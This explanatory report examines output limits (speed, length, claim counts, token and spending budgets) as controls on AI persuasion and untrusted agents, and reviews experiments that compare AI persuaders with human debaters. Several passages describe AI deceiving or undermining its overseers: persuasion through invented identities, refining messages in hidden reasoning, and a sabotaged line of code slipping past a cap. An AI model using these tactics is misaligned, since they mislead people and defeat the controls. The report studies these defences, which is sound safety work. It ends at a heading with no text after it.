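# Output bandwidth limits as a control on dangerous AI capabilities

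## What can be limited in a model's output, and why it might reduce harm

An output bandwidth limit caps the speed, length, density or total amount of what an AI system may write or send. It is appealing as a safety measure because developers can apply it without changing the model itself. A chatbot limited to forty words a minute might persuade fewer people, and an AI hacker that has to stop after a fixed amount of work might break into fewer systems. Both effects are uncertain because most caps in use today exist for other reasons, and researchers have tested very few of them as safeguards.

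### How a model writes, and what an agent is

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, produces text one token at a time. A token is the unit of text the model reads and writes, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. At each step the model takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. A 300-word answer takes about 400 rounds of this. Every token passes through the developer's servers before it reaches a reader, so the developer can count tokens, hold them back, or break off the loop. (This holds only while the model runs on machines the developer controls. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, runs without the developer's limits.)

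A chatbot stops after writing a reply for a person to read, while an AI agent continues to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines agents as systems that pursue goals using tools such as memory, a web browser and a computer interface, with much less human oversight. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says its agents repeat a cycle in which the model evaluates the prompt, calls a tool and receives the result, until the task is complete. Before an agent can search the web or run a program, the model has to write the command as text, token by token, so a cap on tokens limits an agent's actions as well as its replies.

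### Four things to cap

Speed covers both throughput, the amount of text a system produces per unit of time, and latency, the delay between receiving a message and replying to it. OpenAI's *Rate limits*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's models, lists 5,000 requests and 1,000,000 tokens a minute for the cheapest paid tier on the strongest models. If the model wrote only a tenth of those tokens, it would still produce about 75,000 words a minute, as much as 1,250 typists working at 60 words a minute each. OpenAI sets this allowance for a whole organisation, not for a conversation, so it does not set how fast the model may write to any one person.

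A limit on message length, such as 100 words per reply, is the simplest to picture. Information per message would need a separate limit, because two messages of the same length can carry very different amounts of it. For example, "The bridge opened in 1932, cost six million pounds and carries 160,000 cars a day" makes three claims that a reader could check, while "The bridge is a marvel, and people who live near it would not be without it" makes none worth checking. Persuasion researchers measure this as claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims made per conversation. A limit on claim density is also the hardest to enforce, because a person or another model has to read the text to count its claims, whereas a server can count tokens without understanding them.

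Total volume is the amount a system may produce over a whole task, or an account over a day or a month. Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a guide to one such control, gives the example of an agent that audits code for security holes with a budget of 100,000 tokens. The agent uses 5,000 tokens on reasoning and a first command, 6,800 on reading the result and issuing a second command, and 7,200 on reading the second result and writing its report, which leaves 81,000. The budget counts what the agent reads from its tools as well as what it writes, so it measures somewhat more than output.

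A limit can be set in money instead of tokens. In *Budgets*, a tutorial for Anthropic's customers, Avilla (2026) gave a market-research agent a spending cap of ten cents. The agent made eleven tool calls in about fourteen seconds and paused at twelve cents, slightly over the cap because the platform checks the total only between requests. Avilla raised the cap to five dollars, and the agent resumed and finished the job for a total of $1.83, about fifteen times what it had spent when it paused.

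Capping any one of these quantities leaves the others free, as some simple arithmetic shows:

| Quantity | Unit | Example of a cap | What the cap leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Words or tokens per minute; seconds of delay | 40 words a minute | 57,600 words a day from a single conversation that never stops |
| Length per message | Words or tokens | 100 words | 5,000 words, spread over fifty messages |
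| Information per message | Fact-checkable claims | Two claims | Any amount of flattery, pleading or storytelling |
| Total volume | Tokens or dollars per task or account | 64,000 tokens per task | The whole amount at once, as fast as the servers can run |

The same thing happens by accident in ordinary commercial use. In OpenAI's example, a customer is allowed 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute. If the customer sends 20 requests of 100 tokens each, they reach the request limit with nearly all their tokens unused.

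### Visible text and hidden reasoning

Many current models generate reasoning tokens that users don't see, before and between the visible parts of an answer. The models use these tokens to break the problem down, try approaches and check results. A sample response in OpenAI's *Reasoning models* contains 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning and 162 are the visible answer. On harder problems the hidden part can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and OpenAI suggests that programmers start by reserving at least 25,000 for reasoning and answer together.

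The effect of a cap therefore depends heavily on which text it counts. A cap of 300 visible tokens would not change that sample response, because the answer has only 162. If the cap were 300 tokens in total and the reasoning came first, the model would reach the cap while still reasoning, and the user would receive an empty reply. OpenAI warns programmers that they can pay for reasoning in this way and get no answer.

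According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, reasoning tokens also count toward the maximum for a request to Anthropic's models, even when the customer has chosen not to see them. Customers can get a summary of the reasoning, but no setting returns the raw text. They cannot switch the reasoning off on several of the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

A cap on visible text doesn't stop a model from refining a persuasive message in its hidden reasoning. A model limited to fifty visible words per message could draft ten versions there and send the strongest. A forced delay before each reply would, if anything, give it more time to draft. A cap on total tokens limits hidden drafting too, but it also restricts more of what the model can do, because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts, much of the recent progress in mathematics, coding and science came from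 letting systems use more computation on intermediate steps. So token budgets come up mainly for long technical work such as cyberattacks, and caps on visible text mainly for conversation.

### Three ways a limit might help

Some rough bookkeeping keeps the possible benefits apart. Let *N* be the number of harmful encounters, *h* the damage an average one does if nobody steps in, and *r* the share of that damage that people prevent in time. Then

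total harm = *N* × *h* × (1 − *r*).

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 scam conversations would cause an average loss of $20 each, but banks and victims prevent 10% of the damage, leaving a total loss of $18,000. An output limit could halve that by cutting the number of conversations to 500, cutting the average loss to $10, or giving banks and victims enough time to prevent 55% of the damage.

Lowering *h* means weakening each encounter. The best evidence that this can happen comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026), which found that coached human experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length, but that AI without those limits was more persuasive than they were.

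Raising *r* means giving people time to react. Agents act on their own, which makes it harder for a human to intervene before a failure does damage. Slowing an agent gives its supervisor more time to do so. Egress limits, which cap the rate at which data may leave a secure computing environment, rest on the same reasoning, since the longer a thief needs to copy data out, the more time there is to catch them. But a delay only helps if someone is watching and able to act; otherwise the same harm happens later.

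Lowering *N* reduces total harm, even if each encounter is as bad as before. Similarly, OpenAI advises companies that build on its models to limit each user's usage per day, week or month as a protection against automated, high-volume misuse, and to block or manually review anyone who goes over. Such limits suit harms that grow with volume, such as spam or mass phishing. They do very little where one short answer is enough to cause the harm, as when someone needs a single missing step for a weapon.

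### A user who misuses the model, or a model nobody can trust

Developers may cap output to guard against a user or against the model itself. A user, like the scammer above, may use a working model to cause harm. The model may also be untrusted, meaning that its developer cannot rule out that it is working against them, perhaps because training gave it goals that nobody intended. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls the first problem misuse and the second misalignment.

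A capped user can open more accounts, come back the next day or switch to a competitor, so the cap has to apply to the person across accounts, days and providers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys twenty mechanisms for governing models in use, and lists rate limiting separately from output filtering and sandboxing (running a program in a sealed-off environment). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer rate limiting already. Ansari assessed it against twelve types of adversary, which combine different roles with different levels of skill and resources, and rated it adequate against two, partly adequate against four and not applicable to the other six. That is a respectable result for such a blunt tool, but it rests on one researcher's judgement and not on an experiment.

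With an untrusted model, it matters a lot whether the platform or the model enforces the cap. Anthropic's task budgets, which the company describes as "a soft hint, not a hard cap," show the model a running countdown. They are fine for saving money with a cooperative model, but close to useless as a defence against an untrusted one because they rely on its cooperation. The maximum on tokens per request and the spending cap in Avilla's tutorial are better candidates, because the platform cuts the model off whatever the model does. The Frontier Model Forum likewise lists rate limits under sandboxing, alongside time limits on autonomous operation, as controls that can still contain a model after other safeguards fail.

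A propagandist needs thousands of messages, but an untrusted model might do its damage with one sabotaged line of code. A cap high enough to allow useful work will usually let that line through.

### How this differs from refusals, filters and removing knowledge

The better-known safeguards all depend on subject matter. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and they run content filters, which are separate classifiers that block inputs and outputs that look dangerous. They also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering the training data, or to remove it by "unlearning", which is further training meant to erase something the model has already learned. An output limit applies regardless of subject, so the words of a bomb recipe and of a birthday poem count in the same way. A cap on claims is a partial exception, because counting claims requires interpreting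 the text.

*Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes suppressing a capability from removing it. Output limits clearly suppress it, because the model keeps everything it knows and the capability returns when the cap is lifted. The paper's list of controls for deployed systems covers system prompts, filters, monitoring of the model's reasoning and tracking of information flows, but not caps on the quantity of output, which suggests that the approach is still marginal in this literature.

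A token limit applies whatever the subject, so users can't get around it by rewording a request or breaking it into innocent-looking steps, as they do with refusals. Breaking a request into steps will often use up more of the allowance. But the limit also restricts legitimate users, such as novelists, and it doesn't stop a dangerous message that is short. An output limit therefore makes more sense as an addition to filters and refusals than as a replacement for them.

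### Why today's caps exist

Usage caps on paid chatbots mostly serve purposes other than safety. OpenAI says its rate limits are there to prevent abuse, share access fairly and manage the load on its servers. Its example of abuse is somebody flooding the service with requests to overload it, which threatens OpenAI's computers rather than the people a model might deceive. The limits also loosen as customers spend more. An organisation that has bought a total of $500 of credit may use up to $200,000 worth a month.

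Anthropic's limits have also moved with its supply of chips. When it introduced weekly limits for Claude subscribers, VentureBeat reported, it told them that some people were running Claude around the clock and "impacting system capacity for all." In April 2026, Fortune (2026) described AI companies as short of computing power and Anthropic as apparently the worst off. Anthropic later signed for the whole of a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 processors, and gave that capacity, along with its other recent deals, as the reason for doubling the five-hour limits on its programming agent, Claude Code, for paying subscribers. Nobody chose these numbers by asking at what level a model becomes less dangerous, and a million tokens a minute is far faster than human conversation.

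## Slowing an AI persuader to human speed: the main experiment

The main evidence that an output limit can weaken an AI persuader comes from four studies that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The researchers were testing whether AI could beat skilled humans at changing people's minds, and in the second study they slowed the AI down to find out why it kept winning. This is the closest thing so far to a direct test of an output limit as a safeguard, although the researchers did not design the cap for that purpose and some of its details would make it a poor one.

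### How the studies measured persuasion

Participants in the first three studies began by rating their agreement with a British policy proposal, such as keeping the monarchy, raising the state pension age or banning social media for under-16s. The rating was the average of three answers, each on a scale from 0 to 100. They then held a typed conversation with a persuader, without being told whether it was a person or a machine, and answered the same three questions again. The two took strict turns, and a typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes.

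Answers can change between two sittings for reasons unrelated to persuasion, so a control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. A persuader's effect is the difference between its group's final ratings and the control group's, after adjusting for the issue and each person's starting view. The researchers reported effects in percentage points (pp), where 1 pp is one point on the 0–100 scale. An effect of 10 pp means that average agreement moved by ten points, say from 45 to 55, not that one person in ten changed sides.

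Six models, including ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, served as the AI persuader across the studies. In these three studies, the researchers told every model to persuade by supplying information, because that strategy had worked best in earlier research.

### The human persuaders

Study 1 compared the AI with three groups of people. The random laypeople were recruited through Prolific, a website that finds paid research participants. The selected laypeople came from the same pool but had made it through a four-round tournament, which involved 1,154 people and 9,475 conversations over three weeks. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international debating competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which issues to argue about, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and earned a bonus for each conversation based on how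 well they did relative to the AI. Study 3 later added professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
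| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues known a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Choice of issues, 8 hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two studies, and even the best, at 9.9 pp, was 4 points below the average AI conversation. The AI also led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 pp. Its lead was widest among people who initially opposed the proposal, presumably the people a propagandist most wants to reach.

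### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

In Study 1, the elite debaters wrote 54 words per reply in about 95 seconds, or 34 words a minute. The AI wrote 294 words in under a second, or more than 17,000 words a minute. Participants couldn't read that fast, so the gap they experienced was smaller. Each AI reply was a bit more than five times as long as a debater's and came without a wait.

Study 2 tested two ways to close the gap: coaching the humans and slowing the AI. Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could chat with it, read its instructions, see how far each of their own past conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 pp, which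 could be due to chance. Their effect of 9.7 pp was the highest of any human group, but the AI's was still 4.1 pp higher.

The other half of Study 2 held the AI to the debaters' pace. The platform delayed each reply by a random time averaging 92 seconds, and the researchers asked the model for messages of about 51 words. The AI averaged 55 words per message over 1,396 conversations. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 pp to 0.0 (95% CI −1.7 to +1.6), so it could be slightly worse or slightly better than a coached debater. It was 4.2 pp less persuasive than the unconstrained AI in the same study (95% CI 2.8 to 5.5).

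The researchers matched message length but not conversation length. The constrained AI averaged 6.4 turns per conversation, about the same as the unconstrained AI (6.5), while the coached debaters averaged 4.7. If each turn contained one message from the persuader, the constrained AI wrote roughly 350 words to each person and the coached debaters roughly 290, compared with 1,900 for the unconstrained AI. If the researchers had also matched total words, the constrained AI might have been slightly less persuasive than the debaters.

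### Asking a model for 51 words

The delay was easy to enforce because the platform controlled when a reply appeared. Length was harder to control because some models kept writing too much and others too little when asked to stay near the target. The researchers stopped trying to match the length of each message and instead matched the average by changing the requested length every day.

Let *E* be the average length they wanted, *M* the model's average so far, and *p* the share of the planned conversations already complete. If the model writes messages of length *l* from now on, its final average will be *pM* + (1 − *p*)*l*. Setting that equal to *E* and solving for *l* gives

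*l* = (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*).

Suppose the target is 51 words, 40% of the conversations are complete and the model has averaged 60 words. Then *l* = (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 27 / 0.6 = 45. The next day's prompt specifies 45 words, and if the model's remaining messages average that length, the overall average will be 51. Errors become harder to correct as the study nears its end. With 90% of the conversations complete and an average of 56 words, the formula would give a length of six words.

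This is a sensible method for an experiment, which compares averages, but it would protect people poorly. An average of 55 words can mean that one person receives 40-word messages and another receives 90-word messages, and a correction the next day doesn't help the second person. The models in Study 2 complied only loosely with the limit, even though they had no instruction or apparent motive to evade it. Anyone who enforces a cap by prompt should expect compliance to be at least that loose.

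A hard maximum on tokens would enforce a limit on message length, but it cuts a reply off mid-sentence if the reply would have run longer. A workable cap probably needs both an instruction giving the model a target length and a hard maximum slightly above that target.

### What remains after a 30% cut

Across the first two studies, the unconstrained AI's effect was about 13.9 pp. The table above gives 12.9 pp because it includes Study 3. Subtracting the 4.2 pp difference leaves the constrained AI with an effect of about 9.7 pp, a fall of 30%. The confidence interval for the difference is consistent with a fall of between 20% and 40%. The reduction is real but modest, given that the constraints cut each message by four fifths and made people wait a minute and a half for it.

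"Human level" is also too reassuring a description, because the humans were champion debaters with eight hours of coaching. Ordinary people managed 4.7 pp, so the constrained AI was still about twice as persuasive as they were. The cap removed roughly half of the AI's lead over the public and all of its lead over the coached debaters. Unlike a debater, the AI can also talk to many people at once.

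The tie means something different to people who care about the contest itself. *Gradual disempowerment from AI in competitive debating*, an essay by a debater and judge, finds in it "a more mixed picture" of how the two sides compare, depending mostly on what one considers fair. Fairness is a reasonable concern in a sport, but a safety measure doesn't have to be fair to the AI. There is no particular reason to stop at human speed, and a developer could try 20 words if 50 is still too persuasive.

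The researchers tested a single cap in Study 2, calibrated in advance to the debaters. Nobody knows what a 20-word limit would do, how much persuasion each further cut would remove, or whether a milder limit of 150 words would have worked almost as well. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an assessment for the research organisation Forethought, describes the study as adding boosts for the humans and handicaps for the AI until the two sides matched, which makes it sound as if the researchers searched through many settings.

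The constrained AI was also told to persuade with information, a strategy that suits long messages better than 55-word ones. Someone who knew about the cap in advance could choose an approach that needs fewer words, such as a personal story or a lie. Linch recounts a covert experiment in which researchers from Zurich let GPT-4o argue with users of a Reddit forum devoted to changing one's views. The AI's accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of users at changing minds, and their invented identities included a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, which take few words to claim. The 30% may therefore overstate how much a cap would weaken a persuader who adapts to it.

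### Length or delay?

Because the constrained AI was both briefer and slower, Study 2 can't show which of the two mattered. Separating the effects would have required two more groups, one in which the AI wrote short messages instantly and one in which it wrote long messages after a delay. This matters in practice because a length limit and a speed limit are different controls that annoy users in different ways.

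The case that length matters is fairly good. Shorter messages have room for fewer checkable claims, and Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the AI's advantage to such claims. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) varied only length, by changing the maximum number of tokens a model could use to persuade another model. Longer arguments were generally more persuasive, especially on questions with an objective answer, although very long ones could weaken the effect. The study tested only models, which may respond to length differently from people.

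Earlier evidence also suggests that a persuader needs little text. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study led by Hackenburg, compared full conversations with a single persuasive message of 200 words. The conversations were 41% more persuasive with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. A single message, with no chance to answer objections, therefore had about 70% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o and about two thirds with GPT-4.5. On that evidence, a limit strict enough to forbid conversation would reduce persuasion by about as much as the cap in Study 2.

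The evidence on delay is mixed, and it comes from research on how people judge chatbots' answers, not on persuasion. Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, made people wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds before an answer began to appear. Those who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful than those who waited 9 or 20, and ratings did not differ between the two longer waits.

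*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed votes on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. To save money, the site sometimes replayed a stored answer, which filled the screen in a fraction of a second, instead of generating a new one as the visitor watched. The same stored text won 57% of its decisive votes when it unfolded on the screen and 29% when it appeared all at once. If anything similar holds for persuasion, replying instantly may not help a persuader, and a short delay could even make it more persuasive.

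Among answers that appeared gradually on the screen, Chen and colleagues found no detectable further gain in votes from longer waits. Only 22% of visitors asked a second question, and that share fell by 1.3 percentage points with each doubling of the wait.

Message length probably accounted for most of the effect in Study 2. This is a guess, because a 92-second wait is far longer than those Tan and colleagues tested and could affect people in ways that a 20-second wait does not. Delay might also matter more in ordinary life than in the experiment. The number of turns hardly changed when the AI slowed down, but participants were paid about £12 an hour, which gave them a reason to wait, while someone using a chatbot for free at home can leave.

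### Paid volunteers typing to strangers

A larger reason payment matters is that all these effects were measured in people who had agreed to spend a quarter of an hour discussing a political proposal, which most people seldom do with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people haven't agreed to such a discussion. They built a general-purpose chatbot, gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it, and then had it argue covertly with some of them for eight weeks. They instructed it to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening.

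After five weeks, the subject had come up for only a third of the people in the covert group, and the figure reached only 60% even after the researchers added economic news stories and suggested topics. The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views are spread). A single open conversation on the same subject, at the end of the study, moved it by 0.36. In a yes-or-no vote, these effects would equal shifts of about 1 percentage point for eight weeks of hints and 21 percentage points for the one conversation.

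This supports the idea that a persuader needs room to make its case. It isn't a clean test, because the covert chatbot differed from the open one in more than how much it wrote, and it often had no chance to argue at all. An output cap like the one in Study 2 would make the open conversation less persuasive, but it would have little effect on a chatbot that already limits itself to a passing remark.

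The experiment also based human speed on typing. People speak at around 150 words a minute, more than four times the debaters' pace, so a voice assistant could stay within human limits and still deliver far more than the constrained AI did. The setup slowed typed replies too, because Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and the human persuaders couldn't start a reply until the other person had finished. A campaigner with a file of prepared answers would be quicker, and a cap based on that campaigner's speed would be looser.

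The persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and the researchers caution that the AI's lead may not hold against people whom the audience already knows and trusts. Linch gives more weight to the apparent scarcity of successful AI persuasion in the real world than to any of the experiments, and places current systems somewhere between the median human and the median professional. That seems to give a little too little weight to such a large set of preregistered studies, but it is a fair warning against treating 13.9 pp as a forecast of real-world effects.

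### Months later

The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, about 15% of its original size, when the researchers invited everyone back in September 2026 and asked the same questions again. This was typically ten months after the conversation for Studies 1 and 2 and five months after it for Study 3. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially. Unlike the studies, the follow-up was not preregistered.

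Other measurements fit a steep early decline. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that took a favourable view of it, and 60% of the effect remained after three weeks. In both cases, much of the effect was gone within weeks, but the figures aren't points on a single curve because the models, topics and participants all differ.

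If the constrained AI's effect fades at the same rate as the unconstrained AI's, the difference of 4.2 percentage points on the day of the conversation will have shrunk to about 0.6 points by the follow-up. A cap on each conversation therefore helps most when a decision comes soon afterwards, as with a vote the next morning or a bank transfer that a scammer wants within the hour. A single conversation has little effect on people's opinions by the time of an election ten months later, with or without a cap.

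A persuader who wants a lasting effect has to come back, and a limit on each conversation doesn't prevent that. A second capped conversation would need to add only 4.2 percentage points, less than half of what the first achieved, to make up for the effect lost to the cap. Whether it would add that much is unknown. Velez and colleagues found no clear build-up over eight weeks, but people in their covert group averaged only two or three conversations that touched on the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the questions for future research. Until someone runs that experiment, it would be better to limit lasting influence by capping the total a system writes to one person over weeks or months than by capping the words in each chat.

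## How the number of factual claims affects persuasion

If the constrained AI was weaker mainly because its messages were short, the most likely reason is that they had room for fewer facts. Claim density, or the number of claims per conversation, strongly predicted persuasion in both of the large studies that Hackenburg led. A developer might therefore cap the number of claims instead of the length of messages. But researchers have not shown that the link is causal, and they found no sign of it when they measured people's actions instead of their opinions.

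### How researchers count and check claims

The counting method comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, whose three experiments produced more than 91,000 persuasive conversations between British adults and 19 models. These were too many to check by hand, so the researchers used two models. GPT-4o listed the checkable claims in each AI message. A version of GPT-4o with web search then looked up each claim and scored it from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), with a short justification and links to its sources. Claims scoring above 50 counted as accurate. This method found 466,769 claims in 668,823 messages, an average of 0.7 per message.

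Two professional fact-checkers also counted the claims in 198 of the messages and scored their accuracy. Their counts correlated with the model's at 0.87 and their accuracy scores at 0.84, where 1 is perfect. That is good enough for comparing averages over thousands of conversations, but less reassuring for a safeguard that has to judge each message individually. The test messages also all came from a single model.

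### More claims, and more false ones

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports an experiment in which researchers randomly gave each AI one of eight instructions, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or presenting facts and evidence. The instruction to use facts produced the most claims and the most persuasion, 10.6 percentage points (pp) compared with 8.3 pp for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with 0.30 pp more persuasion (95% CI 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation was 0.77, but its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, so the true relationship could be very weak or almost perfect.

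In a broader analysis that also covered differences between models and training methods, claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions and 75% among models that companies had trained for release. Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* describes work by researchers in the United States, Canada and Poland, who likewise attributed persuasion more to the accumulation of factual claims than to psychological manipulation.

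Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information raised the number of factual claims it made per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25, and lowered the share that were accurate from 78% to 62%. Taking 10 and 25 as round numbers, accurate claims roughly doubled, from about 8 to about 15 per conversation, while inaccurate claims more than quadrupled, from about 2 to nearly 10.

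David Rand, one of the researchers, explained in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a bot that needs enough facts will "run out of good ones" and use worse ones to make up the number. The most persuasive combination of model, instruction and training fits that pattern. It moved people's views by 15.9 percentage points and made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The averages over all conditions were 9.4 percentage points and 5.6 claims, with 16% inaccurate.

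### What the constrained AI lost

In the 2026 experiments, limiting the AI to a debater's speed and message length cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues had predicted that this would make the AI seem less informative but not much less pleasant, and participants' ratings afterwards mostly matched this prediction. On 0–100 scales, the strength of the AI's arguments and the amount people felt they had learned each fell by about 11.8 points, while feeling understood fell by 6.8 and enjoyment by 6.4. Participants also rated the AI 7.5 points higher on how human it seemed.

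The constraint affected information most, but a partner who takes a minute and a half to send two sentences is also less enjoyable to talk to, which could account for some of the lost persuasion.

The researchers then compared 13 conditions, covering the human groups and the AI persuaders, by plotting each one's average effect against its average number of claims on a logarithmic scale. The claim count accounted for 89% of the variation between conditions (R² = 0.89). The fit was just as good among the human groups alone and among the AI persuaders alone, so the relationship is not only due to AI making more claims and also persuading better. Because the fit is based on 13 averages, it is much weaker evidence of how any one person will respond to any one claim.

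### Diminishing returns

The two studies don't agree on what a claim is worth. The constrained AI made 25 fewer claims than the unconstrained one. At 0.30 pp per claim it should have lost

25 × 0.30 = 7.5 pp,

but it lost only 4.2 pp. Even the lowest slope in the 2025 interval, 0.23, predicts a loss of 5.75 pp, slightly more than the top of the interval for the observed loss (5.5 pp).

Part of the gap may come from differences between the studies, which used different models and issues. The more interesting possibility is that later claims add less than earlier ones, which is also what a logarithmic scale implies: each doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount. A curve of that kind through the two AI conditions makes a doubling worth

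4.2 × ln 2 / ln(37/12) ≈ 2.6 pp.

On this curve, the twelfth claim adds about 0.3 pp and the thirty-seventh about 0.1 pp. A cap of 25 claims per conversation would reduce persuasion by only 1.5 pp, while a cap of six would reduce it by nearly 7 pp, bringing the AI down to roughly the level of the selected laypeople. The figure for six is not very reliable because it is extrapolated from two points. We can be more confident that, if returns diminish, a high cap has almost no effect and a useful cap has to be low enough for users to notice.

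### Why a word limit removes fewer facts than words

Dividing the words each AI wrote per conversation by the claims it made gives

1,911 / 37 ≈ 52 words per claim without the constraint, and

352 / 12 ≈ 29 words per claim with it.

The cap cut the model's word count by 82% but its number of claims by only 68%. The model made twelve claims in 350 words, whereas at its old rate of claims per word it would have made about seven. On the curve above, the five additional claims correspond to about 2 pp of persuasion, so the cap might have reduced persuasion by about 50% more if the model had kept its old rate.

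The models were instructed to persuade with information, but they weren't told to compress it. When space ran short, they seem to have dropped explanations and pleasantries first. A person trying to beat a word limit could presumably pack the facts even tighter. If claims are what persuades people, this is a reason to count claims instead of words, even though it takes more work.

### Whether the claims themselves do the persuading

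The researchers randomly assigned instructions in 2025 and output constraints in 2026, but they did not vary the number of claims on its own in either case. A model told to cite evidence also sounds more authoritative and argues more logically. The constrained AI was less informative, but it was also briefer and slower. A clean test would change only the number of claims and hold length, delay and style fixed.

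Some of the evidence favours the number of claims over length. When Hackenburg and colleagues put the number of words and the number of claims into the same statistical model, the number of claims had the stronger association with persuasion. It also predicted which humans were more persuasive, and humans differ much less in speed from one another than from an AI.

The coached debaters fit the pattern less well. Coaching raised their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from about three to between four and five. The constrained AI made about twelve claims, yet both had a persuasive effect of 9.7 pp. The curve through the two AI conditions predicts about 6 pp for the debaters. Evidently something besides the number of claims made them persuasive, perhaps better judgement about which argument to use.

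The researchers' estimate depends on whether the constrained AI is included. Without it, humans were 0.9 pp less persuasive than an AI that made the same number of claims. With it, they were 1.4 pp more persuasive. Neither difference is clearly distinguishable from zero, so the number of claims could account for most of the AI's lead, but the change of sign is a reason to treat that explanation with caution.

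*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a later experiment that gave a newer OpenAI model the same fact-based instruction and counted claims the same way. The model made about 8.5 claims per conversation and moved people by 12.6 points, close to what the unconstrained AI achieved with 37 claims. The comparison favors the newer model, because the experiment used issues on which people had already proved persuadable and did not subtract the change in a group that had a neutral chat. Even so, it would be a mistake to assume that a limit of, say, ten claims would reduce persuasion to a known level.

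Hackenburg and colleagues list three possible reasons why more claims go with more persuasion, and say that their data can't separate them. Each has different consequences for a cap:

- Every claim may add a little to the case. A cap would then work as intended, and there would be no easy way around it except to choose better claims.
- More claims may raise the chance of hitting on the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. An AI that first asked what mattered to the person could then do well with two or three, and a cap would mainly stop persuaders who don't bother to ask.
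- People may take the sheer number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. A cap would remove that impression even if every claim it blocked were trivial.

Diminishing returns are consistent with the second idea, since more arguments do little to persuade someone who has already heard the right one. But the 2025 experiments found that giving models information about the person increased persuasion by only 0.43 percentage points on average, less than one would expect if persuasion depended mainly on finding the right argument.

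### Confidence as a rival explanation

AI may also persuade because it sounds confident. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a ten-question quiz for money while a partner tried to talk them into a right or wrong answer. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human paid for succeeding. People went along with Claude 67.5% of the time and with the humans 59.9%. Claude's lead was larger when it argued for wrong answers (10.3 percentage points) than for right ones (3.5 points).

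Liu and colleagues then looked for features of the text that could explain this lead. They measured word count, emotional tone and three markers of conviction: hedges such as "maybe", boosters such as "deeply", and maximizers such as "completely" and "totally". Only maximizers were statistically significant when all five features were included in one model.

This is weaker evidence against claim density than it first appears, because the number of claims was not among the five features studied. Maximizers accounted for about 1.4 points of a lead of roughly 8. The estimate for word count was much larger, at 4.8 points, but too imprecise to rule out zero, because Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans 14, leaving few responses of similar length to compare. In a follow-up test by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek v3 used maximizers more often than Claude but was less persuasive.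 They also warn that maximizers may be a proxy for an unmeasured feature of AI text.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked for the same markers in their own conversations. Their AI used fewer maximizers, boosters and hedges than the human persuaders, and adjusting for all three did not reduce its advantage. Conviction therefore seems to explain little or none of the AI's advantage on political opinions. It may explain the advantage in quizzes, where one answer is correct and a confident tone is a sensible clue to whether the other person knows it.

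### Getting people to act

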